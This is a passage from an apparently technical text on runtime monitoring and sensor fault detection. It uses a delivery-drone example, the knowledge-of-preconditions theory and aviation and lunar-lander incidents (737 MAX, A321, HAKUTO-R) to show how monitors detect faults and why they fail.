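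Careful reading is a weak safeguard against any of this. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether sets of signal temporal logic formulas would keep a game character out of harm and let it complete its task. On average they were right 45% of the time. They tended to accept what they read, so they did worse on invalid specifications, which are the more dangerous ones to misjudge in a safety review. Engineers now also use language models to draft formulas from English. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau* warns that these drafts need accurate human supervision, which Siu and colleagues found people are bad at providing.

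It is safer to run the formula on short traces whose correct verdict everyone already agrees on, including some it must reject. For the drone, the traces would cover a laser that stops sending data, a monitor that restarts at 20 m, a reading of exactly 3.0 m, and a height check that passed a minute ago.

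## What the system must know before it acts

The drone's precondition concerns only its height, but a drone that never breaks the rule must be able to tell, at every release, that its height has been safe. In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) calls this the Knowledge of Preconditions principle: if a condition is necessary for an action, then knowing that the condition holds is also necessary.

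Moses illustrates this with a cash machine. A bank allows its machines to pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. When a machine cannot reach the bank's computers, it refuses a modest withdrawal even to a customer with a large balance. The bank's rule concerns only the account, but a machine that paid this customer would also pay someone with an empty account during the same outage, because it could not tell the two apart.

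The refusal is a false alarm, but no cleverer program would have avoided it. The machine needed a working connection.

### Runs, local states and the proof

The principle is a theorem, and it rests on four definitions:

- A run is one complete history of the system and its surroundings. Let $R$ be the set of all runs that the designer considers possible.
- The local state is the information that the software can use when it decides what to do. For the drone, this is its stored readings, their timestamps and its clock.
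- Two situations, each a moment in some run, are indistinguishable if the local state is the same in both.
- The software knows a fact in a given situation if the fact is true in every situation in $R$ that is indistinguishable from it.

Knowledge in this sense involves no awareness, and Moses applies the definition even to a light switch.

The theorem also requires the action to depend only on the local state, so the same local state always leads to the same decision. Moses calls such an action "conscious". Suppose that $P$ is true at every release in every run in $R$. Suppose also, for contradiction, that the drone at some point releases its package without knowing $P$.

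1. By the definition of knowledge, $R$ contains another situation with the same local state in which $P$ is false.
2. The release depends only on the local state, so the drone releases its package in that situation too.
3. The drone therefore releases its package while $P$ is false, which contradicts the assumption that $P$ is true at every release.

Step 2 fails if something other than the local state can cause the action. If a worn latch lets the hook spring open, the theorem does not apply, and the safety case has to deal with the latch separately. A slow hook causes a subtler problem because the package falls some time after the software decides to release it. When the software decides, it must know that $P$ will be true when the hook opens.

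Suppose the laser reads 2.9 m. Its error is at most 0.3 m, so the true height is between 2.6 and 3.2 m. A drone with only this reading does not know that it is at or below 3 m, so it has to refuse even if its true height is 2.6 m. A reading of 2.7 m or less would be enough for that instant. To know about the whole second, the drone also needs the limit on vertical speed, which removes from $R$ the runs in which it shoots up and back down between readings.

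Moses points out that engineers must both get the necessary information to the component that acts and make that component detect that it has the information. The definition of knowledge covers only the first job, because it doesn't account for how hard the facts are to work out. Suppose the laser reads 2.9 m and the barometer, which can be off by 1.5 m, reads 1.4 m. The barometer alone rules out any height above 2.9 m, so the drone knows, in Moses's sense, that it is low enough. A program that uses only the laser reading will still not let the drone act. Better software could avoid this false alarm with the same sensors.

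### Knowledge is relative to the runs the designer allowed

In Moses's example, whether a light switch in the "on" position knows that the lamp is lit depends on the set of runs $R$. If the bulb, cord and plug work in every run, the switch knows. If $R$ also includes a run with a burnt-out bulb, the switch no longer knows, even though neither the switch nor the lamp has changed.

The main limit of the principle is that what the software knows depends on which runs the designer includes in $R$. Suppose the designer includes only runs in which the laser is off by at most 0.3 m. A drone that hovers at 60 m and gets readings near zero then "knows" that it is close to the ground, because $R$ contains no run in which those readings come from 60 m. The proof cannot reveal this error. It guarantees that whatever the software knows is true in the runs in $R$, but a fault outside $R$ can make the software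 treat a false conclusion as certain, as the readings at Pendleton did when it registered a landing in mid-air. Reviewers of a check should therefore ask early on which sensor faults the designer left out of $R$, and on what evidence.

Adding every conceivable fault to $R$ doesn't solve the problem either, because adding runs can only reduce what the drone knows. If the laser's error has no limit, every reading is compatible with every height, so the drone never learns anything for certain from the laser. The alternative error model for the drone has this effect, because a normal distribution gives some probability to errors of any size. Under that model, even after ten readings of 1 m, the drone does not know that it is below 3 m, because the chance that it is higher is very small but not zero. By the principle, a drone that must never be wrong could then never release anything.

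### Acting on a high probability

*Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) relaxes the requirement that $P$ hold at every release. It requires only that $P$ hold with at least a specified probability, given that a release takes place. It also replaces knowledge with a degree of belief $\beta$, the probability of $P$ given the local state. The probabilities that the model assigns to runs determine $\beta$, so the software need not calculate it.

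A system can meet such a requirement while sometimes acting against its own information. In one example, Alice wants to fire at the same moment as Bob, but each message between them has a 10% chance of getting lost. Alice sends two messages. Bob fires if at least one arrives, and he replies "yes" or "no" to tell Alice whether he will fire. Alice fires whatever the reply. When she fires, Bob fires too with probability 99%. But in 0.9% of cases, both her messages get lost, Bob's "no" arrives, and Alice fires although she is certain that Bob will not. If she held back whenever she got a "no", the probability of success when she fires would rise to 99.899%.

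What the requirement does fix is the average belief. Zamir and Moses prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\beta \mid \text{release}] = \Pr(P \mid \text{release}).$$

This holds because, when the releases are grouped by local state, the belief in each group is the share of its cases in which $P$ is true. The average belief across groups, weighted by group size, is therefore the share of all releases in which $P$ is true. This requires that, for a given local state, the decision to act carries no further information about $P$, which is true if the action depends only on the local state or if $P$ concerns only the present and past. The drone's release satisfies both conditions.

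It follows that a system which is nearly always right must usually be nearly sure. Suppose $P$ holds at a release with probability at least $1 - e^2$. Call $D = 1 - \beta$ the doubt. By the equation above, its average at release is at most $e^2$. Markov's inequality states that a quantity which is never negative reaches a value $a$ or more with probability at most its average divided by $a$. With $a = e$, this gives

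$$\Pr(D \ge e \mid \text{release}) \le \frac{e^2}{e} = e.$$

So the belief at release is at least $1 - e$ with probability at least $1 - e$. Zamir and Moses call this probably approximately knowing.

For $e = 0.1$, if $P$ must hold at 99% of releases, then the belief in $P$ must be at least 0.9 in at least 90% of them. Suppose that, on average, 10 of every 1,000 releases are unsafe. If the belief were 0.9 or less at more than 100 of these releases, those alone would produce more than 10 unsafe releases on average. If the requirement allows one unsafe release in a million, $e$ is 0.001, so the belief must be at least 0.999 in at least 99.9% of releases.

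Zamir and Moses show that a system can be right 99% of the time even if its belief rarely reaches 99%. For example, a drone could have a belief of about 98.99% at 99 releases out of 100 and be certain at the remaining one, for an average of 99%.

The bigger worry for a designer is that an average can hide releases made with low belief. A drone that is certain at 980 releases and has a belief of only 50% at the other 20 also averages 99%. If those 20 are the releases in rain, each release in rain has an even chance of endangering someone below. Setting a minimum belief for every release seems much better. Zamir and Moses prove that, under the same independence condition, if the belief is at least $p$ whenever the system acts, then the condition required for acting holds with probability at least $p$ when it acts.

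All of this assumes that beliefs are calculated from the right probabilities. Software that treats sensor errors as independent will compute a high probability of safety from ten safe readings in a row, even if a constant bias produced all ten. So the probabilistic version has the same weakness as the original, because it still depends on having the right set of runs, and it also depends on having the right probabilities for them.

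### Beliefs in verified agent programs

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues, who verify agent programs, use the word "belief" differently. Such a program stores its beliefs, goals and plans as explicit symbols. A car's program might add the belief `gap_safe` when its radar software reports enough room ahead, and might accelerate only while that belief is stored. The belief has no probability attached, and it can be false.

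A typical property to prove is

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\mathit{accelerate} \rightarrow \mathbf{B}\,\mathit{gap\_safe}),$$

where $\mathbf{B}$ means that the program currently has the belief. In words, the car accelerates only if it believes the gap is safe. A model checker can establish this by running the decision-making part of the program against every combination of beliefs that the sensors might supply. The proof therefore does not depend on how often the radar is right.

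What people on the road care about is whether the car accelerates only if the gap is safe. That takes two steps:

| Step | How to support it |
|---|---|
| If the car accelerates, it believes the gap is safe | Proof about the program |
| If the car believes the gap is safe, the gap is safe | Evidence about the sensors and the software that interprets them |

The proof is still useful. It rules out a forgotten check in a rarely used plan, or two plans that together bypass a check that each makes on its own. It also remains valid if the radar is changed, so engineers have to renew only the evidence for the second step. It also narrows the search for the cause when something goes wrong. At Pendleton, for example, a property like "stops the propellers only if it believes the drone has landed" may well have held throughout both crashes.

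The second step contains the part that is hard to prove. By Moses's principle, a car that never accelerates into an unsafe gap must have local states that rule out an unsafe gap whenever it accelerates. Storing `gap_safe` does not guarantee that they do. The belief can also become outdated. If the radar stops sending data and nothing deletes the entry, the car still believes that the gap is safe, and the property still holds. The proof also doesn't show that the car ever moves, because a program that never acquires the belief satisfies the property vacuously.

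### Faults that the observations do not reveal

Designers can also use knowledge to check whether a monitor could work before they build it. Bollig asks whether a monitor that cannot see a fault directly will eventually know that the fault has occurred. Bollig's three verdicts rest on essentially the same definition of knowledge as Moses's theorem.

In one of Bollig's examples, the system sends the same signal forever whether or not a fault occurs, so no monitor can detect the fault. In another, the signal always changes after a fault, so a monitor will eventually detect the fault, but the delay can be arbitrarily long. Detection is of little use for a precondition unless it happens within a known delay.

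A systematic test can determine whether any monitor could detect a fault within $D$ steps without raising false alarms. The test searches the model for two runs that give the monitor identical observations, where a fault occurs in one run at least $D$ steps before the end of the matching stretch and no fault occurs in the other. A suitable monitor exists if and only if there is no such pair. Bollig notes that a computer can decide this in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model and the delay.

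If the model allows a healthy laser to return the same value throughout a steady hover, a monitor that reads only the laser cannot distinguish a hover at 2 m with a healthy laser from a climb with the laser stuck at 2 m. A barometer would separate the two cases once the drone had climbed far enough. The motor commands would also separate them, if the monitor could read them, because after a commanded climb of half a metre the laser's reading should rise unless it is stuck.

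A missing message can also be informative if the monitor can determine when to expect one. In Bollig's basic model, the observer receives an observation, possibly empty, at every step, so it can count steps. In a variant, the observer receives only the signals that steps produce, and may not be able to tell how much time has passed. A clock on board the drone can reveal a gap in the laser data but not its cause. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) notes that a stopped component looks the same from outside as one whose messages all get lost. In its design, components can also send "alive" messages. Receiving one shows that the component was running when it sent the message, but a missing one does not prove that the component has stopped.

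### Lost, repeated, reordered and corrupted messages

So far we have assumed that the monitor receives everything the sensors send. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) points out that if the connection loses messages and the monitor treats what arrives as complete, it can miss a violation or report one that never happened. The monitor therefore has to consider every trace that the connection could have turned into the one it received.

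Suppose a connection's only fault is that it loses messages. The system can still establish that "the laser has passed a self-test at some point" if it receives a message reporting a pass, because the laser must have sent it. It cannot establish that "every height reading so far was in the band", because a lost reading may be the one at 3.4 m, outside the band. The drone's precondition is of this second kind.

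Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, call a verdict trustworthy if it is guaranteed to be correct despite the damage, and a condition immune if the damage never changes its verdict. The self-test condition is not immune to loss, because the only message that reports a pass may get lost, and the monitor will then refuse. But a pass is trustworthy, and for a safety precondition that matters more than immunity.

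The next table covers four conditions and the four kinds of damage that Ferguson and colleagues define. Each entry shows whether the monitor can trust a pass on that condition if the connection does only that kind of damage and the monitor has no other information.

| Condition | Loss | Repetition | Swapped neighbours | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laser has passed a self-test at some point | yes | yes | yes | no |
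| Every height reading so far was in the band | no | yes | yes | no |
| The laser has sent at least ten readings | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The hook closed after a self-test | yes | yes | no | no |

The stream program for the drone combines the second and third conditions, requiring at least ten readings in the last second and none out of band. If the laser sends exactly ten readings a second, loss alone cannot cause a wrong release, because a missing reading lowers the count to nine. But if the reading of 3.4 m is lost and a reading of 2.5 m arrives twice, the monitor counts ten good readings and permits the release. The usual remedy is to number the readings at the sensor and require ten consecutive numbers, which exposes loss, repetition and reordering as long as the numbers themselves arrive intact.

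Kauffman and colleagues prove that a condition immune to one instance of damage is immune to any number. Losing five messages amounts to losing one message five times, so if no single loss ever changes the verdict, five losses can't either. If a condition is immune to loss, designers therefore don't need to estimate how many messages will get lost.

For other conditions, a limit on the amount of damage can help. Ferguson and colleagues introduce EDMon, a logic with operators for what a connection may have done to a trace and for what a finite trace guarantees. With these operators, one can ask which condition on the received data is enough to guarantee the intended condition on the sent data. The useful answer is the weakest such condition, because a condition that is never true also gives the guarantee but would stop the monitor from ever permitting anything.

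Ferguson and colleagues find the weakest sufficient condition in ordinary temporal logic for properties that count readings. If the connection corrupts at most $l$ readings, the monitor must see that something is true in at least $k + l$ of the readings received to be sure that it was true in at least $k$ of the readings sent. For example, if at most two messages can be corrupt and the drone needs three successful self-tests, it should wait for five reported successes. Existing monitoring tools such as RTLola cannot read EDMon formulas, but they can check a count like this one.

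Counting the readings in the band cannot establish the drone's height condition. If at most one reading can be corrupt, ten readings in the band guarantee only that at least nine of the ten original readings were in the band. No pattern of ten values can guarantee all ten, because any one of them may have replaced a reading outside the band. Knowing how the drone can move helps. If it cannot climb or sink faster than 2 m/s, a corrupt reading between two sound ones can hide a rise of at most 0.2 m above the higher of the two true heights around it. The speed limit removes runs from $R$, so the monitor has fewer runs to consider and knows more.

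A second connection to the same sensor can also help, provided that it fails in a different way. In one EDMon result, one connection may swap a single pair of neighbouring readings and the other may corrupt a single reading. Suppose both deliver 4, 3 and 2 m as the first three heights of a descent. The sensor cannot have sent 3, 4, 2 or 4, 2, 3, because the second connection would have had to corrupt two readings to produce 4, 3, 2. So the monitor can rely on the first two readings. It cannot fully rely on the third, because the sensor may have sent 4, 3, 5, 2, with the first connection swapping the last two readings and the second turning the 5 into a 2.

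## Checking that observations agree

A monitor can use numbered messages to confirm that a height reading arrived undamaged, but the reading may already have been wrong when it left the sensor. To catch that error, the software has to compare the reading with a physical limit, another sensor's reading or a model's prediction. The type of comparison determines whether the check can identify the source of a fault or only detect it.

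| Method | What it needs | Can it detect a fault? | Can it identify the faulty source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range or rate-of-change check | One sensor and a physical limit | Only if the reading looks impossible | Yes, if the limit is right |
| Comparison | Two sensors | Yes, if they disagree by enough | No |
| Voting | Three or more sensors | Yes, if they disagree by enough | Yes, if most of them are right |
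| Residual test | A sensor and a model | Sudden errors yes, slow drift often not | Only if the prediction is right |

### Range and rate-of-change checks

A range check rejects values that cannot be real, such as a height of −40 m. A rate-of-change check rejects a jump larger than the vehicle could have made. Its limit must allow for sensor error. If the delivery drone never climbs or sinks faster than 2 m/s, it moves at most 0.2 m between readings. But two successive laser readings can each err by 0.3 m in opposite directions, so readings from a working laser can differ by up to 0.8 m, and any tighter limit will cause false alarms. The check misses errors that grow slowly, such as a laser error growing by 0.1 m/s, which adds only 0.01 m between readings.

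The designer also has to decide how the software handles readings after a jump. Suppose the laser drops from 2.5 m to 0.5 m and stays there. If the software compares each reading with the one before, only the first low reading fails, because the next one agrees with it. If the software compares each reading with the last one it accepted, it will keep rejecting the low readings, even if they are correct because the drone has moved over a shed. One compromise is to allow a difference of 0.6 m for the two sensor errors, plus 2 m for every second since the last accepted reading. The software would then accept the 2 m drop after 0.7 seconds.

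The roll-rate check on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997 used a fixed limit. The aircraft had levelled off at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), both pilots said the autothrottle was engaged and set to hold 210 knots, but the flight recorder showed it was not engaged. The speed fell to about 170 knots and the stall warning went off. The aircraft rolled to extreme bank angles on both sides and lost more than 3,000 feet, and one passenger was seriously injured.

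The computers that draw the cockpit displays checked for unreliable data. When the roll rate exceeded their limit of 40 degrees per second, they reset themselves and ran a self-test lasting several seconds. The captain said the displays were lost for "2 to 3 seconds", with a white diagonal slash in their place. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest". The standby indicators for attitude, airspeed and altitude remained, according to the NTSB letter, although Rushby's short version says the pilots lost all their instruments.

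The NTSB (1997) attributed the upset to the crew, not to the check. The crew let the aircraft slow until it stalled and then did not recover properly. But the check took away accurate data when the pilots most needed it, and the NTSB asked for a software change to prevent such resets during an upset.

Besides the limit, another fault was that the computers blanked every value on the screens when only one was doubtful. Marking the roll angle as doubtful would have deprived the pilots of much less information. Having several display computers didn't help, because they all applied the same limit to the same roll.

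A limit can instead depend on what the vehicle is doing. Adolf and colleagues wrote a monitor for the DLR's research drones that calculates how far the GPS position has moved since the last reading and compares this with the measured velocity multiplied by the elapsed time. If the GPS distance is more than 1 m too long, the monitor reports an invalid signal. It detects a sudden jump of 1.5 m but misses a GPS error that grows by 10 m/s, because the data arrive 50 times a second and the error grows by only 0.2 m between readings. It also misses a GPS position that freezes while the drone flies on, because it does not check whether the GPS distance is too short.

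### Comparing two sensors

With two sensors, the software can subtract one reading from the other and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the designer needs to know how much the readings differ when both sensors are healthy. Under the normal error model, the drone's laser has a standard deviation of 0.1 m and its barometer one of 0.5 m. The variances of independent errors add, so the standard deviation of the difference is

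$$\sigma_d = \sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.51 \text{ m}.$$

A normally distributed quantity lies more than 3.29 standard deviations from its mean one time in 1,000. A false-alarm probability of 1 in 1,000 per reading therefore requires a threshold of 3.29 × 0.51 ≈ 1.68 m. At 10 readings a second, the drone makes 36,000 comparisons an hour, so it will have about 36 false alarms an hour.

Now suppose the laser develops a bias of 1.5 m. The differences scatter around 1.5 m, which is still inside the threshold, and the bias goes unnoticed in about 64% of readings. Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other:

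| Threshold | False alarms | Readings in which a 1.5 m bias goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.31 m | 360 an hour | 36% |
| 1.53 m | 97 an hour | 52% |
| 1.68 m | 36 an hour | 64% |
| 2.49 m | 1 in 28 hours | 97% |

The 1.53 m threshold is three standard deviations, which was the usual rule on the Space Shuttle. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* explains that the designers let a single measurement differ from normal by up to three standard deviations. They let two compared measurements differ by √2 times as much, because the difference between two equally noisy readings has √2 times the standard deviation of one. The standard deviation was hard to find, and the designers usually had to derive it by analysis because hardware tests had not produced enough suitable data. Sometimes the system could not work with an input three standard deviations off, so they tightened the tolerance and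 risked more false alarms.

If sensor errors have hard limits instead of normal distributions, the drone's two height readings can differ by at most 1.8 m when both sensors are healthy, so a threshold of 1.8 m never causes a false alarm. But this threshold gives only a weak guarantee. Suppose the drone is at 6.0 m, a faulty laser reads 2.7 m and a healthy barometer reads 4.5 m. The readings differ by 1.8 m, so the comparison passes, and the drone may release its package at twice the permitted height.

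A failed comparison also does not show which sensor is wrong. If the laser reads 2.0 m and the barometer 4.5 m, the drone may be at 2.0 m with a bad barometer or at 4.5 m with a bad laser. This hardly matters for a release, because the drone can refuse and wait, but it matters a great deal for a system that needs a height to stay in the air. Other evidence can sometimes identify the bad sensor. When only two units of a set remained on the Shuttle, the logic used their built-in self-tests, although these detect only broken parts.

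### Several failures in a row

Designers often reduce false alarms by requiring several failed comparisons in a row. If the drone's errors are independent from one reading to the next, two consecutive false failures have a probability of 1 in a million, or about one false alarm every 28 hours of flight. Requiring three in a row reduces that to about one every 28,000 hours.

Waiting for three failures in a row slows detection. A laser with a 1.5 m bias fails a single comparison 36% of the time, so the first failure comes after about 3 readings on average, but the first run of three failures takes about 31 readings, or 3 seconds. The drone needs only one safe second, or about ten readings, before a release. If those ten readings are independent, the biased laser has about a 1% chance of passing every comparison, but a 75% chance of avoiding three failures in a row.

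So the same drone should probably use two rules. A single failed comparison should block a release, since a false alarm only makes the drone hover a little longer and would affect about 1% of attempts. Declaring the laser broken for the rest of the flight has much more serious consequences, so it makes sense to wait for repeated failures first.

All of these figures come from multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Barometer errors usually aren't. A change in air pressure or in the airflow around the drone lasts for many readings, so a barometer that is 1.5 m off now will probably be about 1.5 m off a tenth of a second later. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the barometer's error stays the same for a whole second and only the laser's errors are independent:

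| | Independent errors | Constant barometer error |
|---|---|---|
| Three false failures in a row | 1 in a billion | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 1.5 m laser bias passes ten comparisons in a row | about 1% | about 52% |

Ten readings then carry little more information about the barometer than one. False failures still average 36 per hour, but they arrive in bursts, so a rule that requires consecutive failures does not filter them out. Averaging ten differences would reveal a 1.5 m bias almost every time if the errors were independent, but it fails here because the errors are nearly the same in all ten. Before multiplying probabilities, an engineer has to find out how long the errors last from flight recordings, because a bench test in still air won't show this.

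### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had two sensors for its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but a function called MCAS used only one at a time. MCAS moves the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack is high. It does this to make the control column feel heavier, as US regulations require. It works only in manual flight with the flaps up.

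Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The US regulator, the FAA (2020), found that wrong data from a single sensor had activated MCAS. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor and nobody had noticed. As long as the reading stayed high, MCAS reset each time the pilots used the electric trim switch, and pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released it. Each command moved the stabilizer further, whatever its current position, until the crew could no longer counter it with the control column alone.

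A comparison of the two sensors existed, but it only triggered a warning message to the pilots. Because of a software error in the display system, that message worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

In the redesign, each flight control computer reads both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, the computer disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. Boeing derived the 5.5-degree threshold from the sensors' tolerances and from normal, brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The warning message to the pilots has a looser threshold, 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds.

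If the two readings are close enough, the computer outputs the median of the two readings and its previous output. With readings of 4 and 6 degrees and a previous output of 4, the result is 4. If the second reading then swings to 2 degrees, the result is still 4, so a small oscillation in one sensor has no effect. A steady bias of less than 5.5 degrees can still affect the output. The result always lies between the two readings, but the method cannot determine which of them is closer to the truth.

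Because some errors will still get through, the redesign also limits what MCAS can do with a wrong input. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises above its threshold, and it moves the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees. A limit on total stabilizer movement ensures that pilots can always hold the aircraft level with the control column alone.

MCAS can still end up relying on a single sensor. The FAA distinguishes failures that the electronics can detect, such as a broken wire, from "valid erroneous" data, such as the output of a bent vane. When the electronics detect a failure, MCAS continues to use the other sensor without a second reading to check it against. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because MCAS could then make only one limited command.

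Several commenters on the redesign, including the families of those who died on Flight 302, objected to the limited redundancy. The FAA replied in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) that the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS, so MCAS need not survive a single failure. Two sensors are enough provided the system can stop using both.

Boeing also added a comparison between the two flight control computers. In test flights, the comparison set off a warning light because the computers were using slightly different input data. In the final design, the standby computer uses the same data as the active one. This removes that cause of false alarms, but the comparison can then detect only a faulty computer, not a faulty input, as with Rushby's self-checking pair.

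### Voting among three or more sensors

With three sensors, the software can take the middle value. Butler (2008), in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, explains why this works when at most one sensor is faulty. The middle value either comes from a healthy sensor or lies between the readings of two healthy sensors, so it is acceptable in both cases.

Suppose the drone also had a radar altimeter, and the three heights were 2.4 m from the laser, 2.6 m from the radar and 3.1 m from the barometer. The middle value is 2.6 m. If the laser fails and reads 9 m, the middle value is 3.1 m, while the average would be 4.9 m. Taking the middle value masks the fault, but to identify the faulty sensor, the software has to look for one that differs from the other two by more than a threshold while those two agree.

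The Shuttle's designers planned to compare the sensor readings, discard any that diverged too far, and take the middle of three or the average of two. NASA reports that "virtually nothing proved to be simple". For example, the readings had to come from the same moment, or a healthy sensor could look wrong because its data were older.

The Shuttle hardly rotates in orbit, so healthy gyroscopes, which measure rotation, read close to zero. A gyroscope that has failed and reads zero agrees with them, and even four gyroscopes were not enough to detect such a failure. The logic could later exclude a healthy gyroscope, or two of them if two others had failed unnoticed. The first remedy prevented this, but it made the selected signal switch frequently between gyroscopes, which added noise to the flight controls and made the thrusters burn significantly more fuel.

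The delivery drone has the same problem when it hovers, because a stuck laser can still agree with the other sensors. It would be sensible to require that the sensors also agreed during the descent, when a stuck laser's readings would have differed from the others.

Voting can itself fail. Butler notes that defects in the voting logic caused most of the problems found in flight tests of an experimental F-16. Computers can also vote correctly but reach different results if a faulty unit sends them different values. NASA's *Test Stories* reports that this happened on the Shuttle more than once, and that the immediate cause of such disagreements is typically poorly designed fault handling.

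### When sensors fail together

Voting assumes that most of the sensors are right. That assumption failed on 5 November 2014 on an Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. According to an interim report by the German accident investigators, BFU (2015), two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors froze within about a minute of each other and kept reporting roughly 4.5 degrees.

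The flight computers reject a sensor when it strays too far from the mean of all three. If two frozen sensors read $a$ and the healthy one reads $b$, the mean is $(2a+b)/3$. The healthy sensor is then $\tfrac{2}{3}|b-a|$ from the mean, always twice as far as each frozen one, at $\tfrac{1}{3}|b-a|$. The computers therefore reject the healthy sensor first, and they did reject it on this flight.

By then the harm had begun, because the computers used only the first two sensors as long as neither had been rejected. The A321's stall protection pushes the nose down when the angle of attack reaches a threshold, which is lower at higher speeds. As the aircraft accelerated, the threshold fell to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen readings. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the nose dropped, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The crew stopped the descent after about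 a minute but had to keep pulling on the sidestick for most of an hour. Technicians on the ground worked out from the transmitted data that two sensors were probably frozen, and the crew regained normal handling by switching off one of the units that supplied the wrong values.

Other aircraft have had similar failures. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an Airbus A320 that crashed near Perpignan in 2008, killing seven people, after water from a rinse three days earlier froze inside two of its angle-of-attack sensors. EASA (2012), the European regulator, reported that all three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A330 blocked during a climb. Voting among the three sensors could not have helped in that case.

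After the A321 incident, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2015) required airlines to replace the captain's and first officer's sensors with a make that works better in bad weather. It allowed one of the older makes to stay in the standby position. Mixing makes also helps because two different designs are less likely to freeze at the same moment.

A common-cause fault is a single event that produces several errors at once. Butler's examples include software bugs, compiler errors, manufacturing defects, lightning and a shared power supply. Such faults can make it much more likely that two sensors fail together. If each sensor fails on one flight in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail on one flight in 100 million. If just 1% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables both, both will fail on about one flight in a million.

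Replacing the drone's barometer with a second laser would lower the comparison threshold from 1.68 m to 0.47 m, and the check would almost always detect a 1.5 m bias in one laser. But both lasers would measure the distance to the same hedge, and fog would impair both. The barometer gives a much looser comparison, but neither problem affects it.

Software can also create a common cause of error. Air pressure changes with the weather, so a designer might have the drone regularly correct its barometric height to match the laser. A slowly growing laser error would then pass into the barometric height, and the two heights would agree even though both were wrong.

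### Comparing a measurement with a prediction

A model of how the vehicle moves can stand in for a further sensor. A Kalman filter, the standard method for this, alternates between two steps. It predicts the state from the previous estimate and the known motion, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. The difference between the measurement and the prediction is the residual, and a large residual suggests a fault. In symbols,

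$$\nu = z - H\hat{x}, \qquad S = HPH^{\top} + R, \qquad \text{accept } z \text{ if } \ \nu^{\top} S^{-1} \nu \le \gamma.$$

Here $z$ is the measurement, $\hat{x}$ the predicted state, and $H$ the matrix that converts a state into the measurement it should produce. $P$ describes the uncertainty of the prediction and $R$ that of the sensor, so $S$ is the expected covariance of the residual $\nu$. If the model is right and the errors are normally distributed, the quantity on the left of the test follows a chi-squared distribution, which the designer uses to find the threshold $\gamma$ for a chosen false-alarm probability. For a single measured quantity and a false-alarm probability of 1 in 1,000, $\gamma$ is 10.8, so the test accepts residuals of magnitude up to $3.29\sqrt{S}$.

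Suppose the drone can predict its next height with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. The laser's standard deviation is 0.1 m, so $\sqrt{S}$ is 0.11 m and the limit is 0.37 m. A sudden laser error of 1.5 m fails this check at once, whereas a check against the barometer would have missed it in 64% of readings.

Slow drift is much harder to catch, because every reading that the filter accepts also shifts the next prediction. With these numbers, the filter moves its estimate by a fifth of each residual. If the laser drifts by 0.01 m per reading, the residual settles at 0.05 m, because a fifth of that equals the drift per reading. Noise aside, the residual stays well below the limit of 0.37 m. After 15 seconds the laser is off by 1.5 m, and the estimate is off by almost as much.

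The remedy is to test the residuals as a group. In a correct filter, the residuals are independent and scatter around zero, so the average of 100 should be within about 0.04 m of zero. With an average of 0.05 m, the test would usually detect the drift after 10 seconds, but the laser would already be 1 m off by then. The test does not show whether the laser or the model is drifting, because a biased accelerometer could produce the same residuals.

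When a system has several sensors, the pattern of failed tests helps locate the fault. If the barometer and the prediction agree with each other but not with the laser, the laser is probably at fault. Schumann et al. automate this reasoning by combining temporal-logic monitors with a Bayesian network, which calculates the probability of each fault given the evidence. They demonstrate the method on data from an experimental NASA drone. Satellite-navigation receivers use a related method to find a faulty satellite.

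### HAKUTO-R and the way back from a rejection

On 26 April 2023, Japanese time, ispace's HAKUTO-R lander was descending towards a site inside the Moon's Atlas crater. SpaceNews reports that the altitude calculated from the lander's motion sensors at first matched the readings of its laser rangefinder. When the lander crossed the crater's rim, the ground below dropped by about 3 km, and the measured altitude rose by the same amount.

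The rangefinder's reading was correct, but it differed from the estimate by more than the software allowed, so the software classified it as a sensor fault and blocked the rangefinder's data from then on. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) explains that this filter was meant to keep the lander stable if the sensor failed. The lander's estimated altitude reached zero while it was still about 5 km up. It kept descending at about 1 m/s until its fuel ran out, then fell and hit the surface at more than 100 m/s. The final error was larger than the 3 km step, presumably because other errors had built up in the estimate without altimeter data to correct them.

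The designers had checked the sensor against a prediction that they had not adequately checked against the terrain. ispace originally planned to land on a plain with few craters, but changed the site after the main design review in February 2021. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that the company settled on the final target only a month before the launch in December 2022. ispace had simulated many landings, but the simulations did not adequately represent the ground along the new route.

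The same thing can happen to the delivery drone on a small scale. Suppose it hovers 2.5 m above a lawn and then drifts over a terrace 1.5 m lower. The laser correctly reads 4.0 m, but the barometer and the prediction still give 2.5 m because both are calculated as if the ground were level. A majority vote would reject the one correct reading and allow a release from 4 m, above the 3 m limit.

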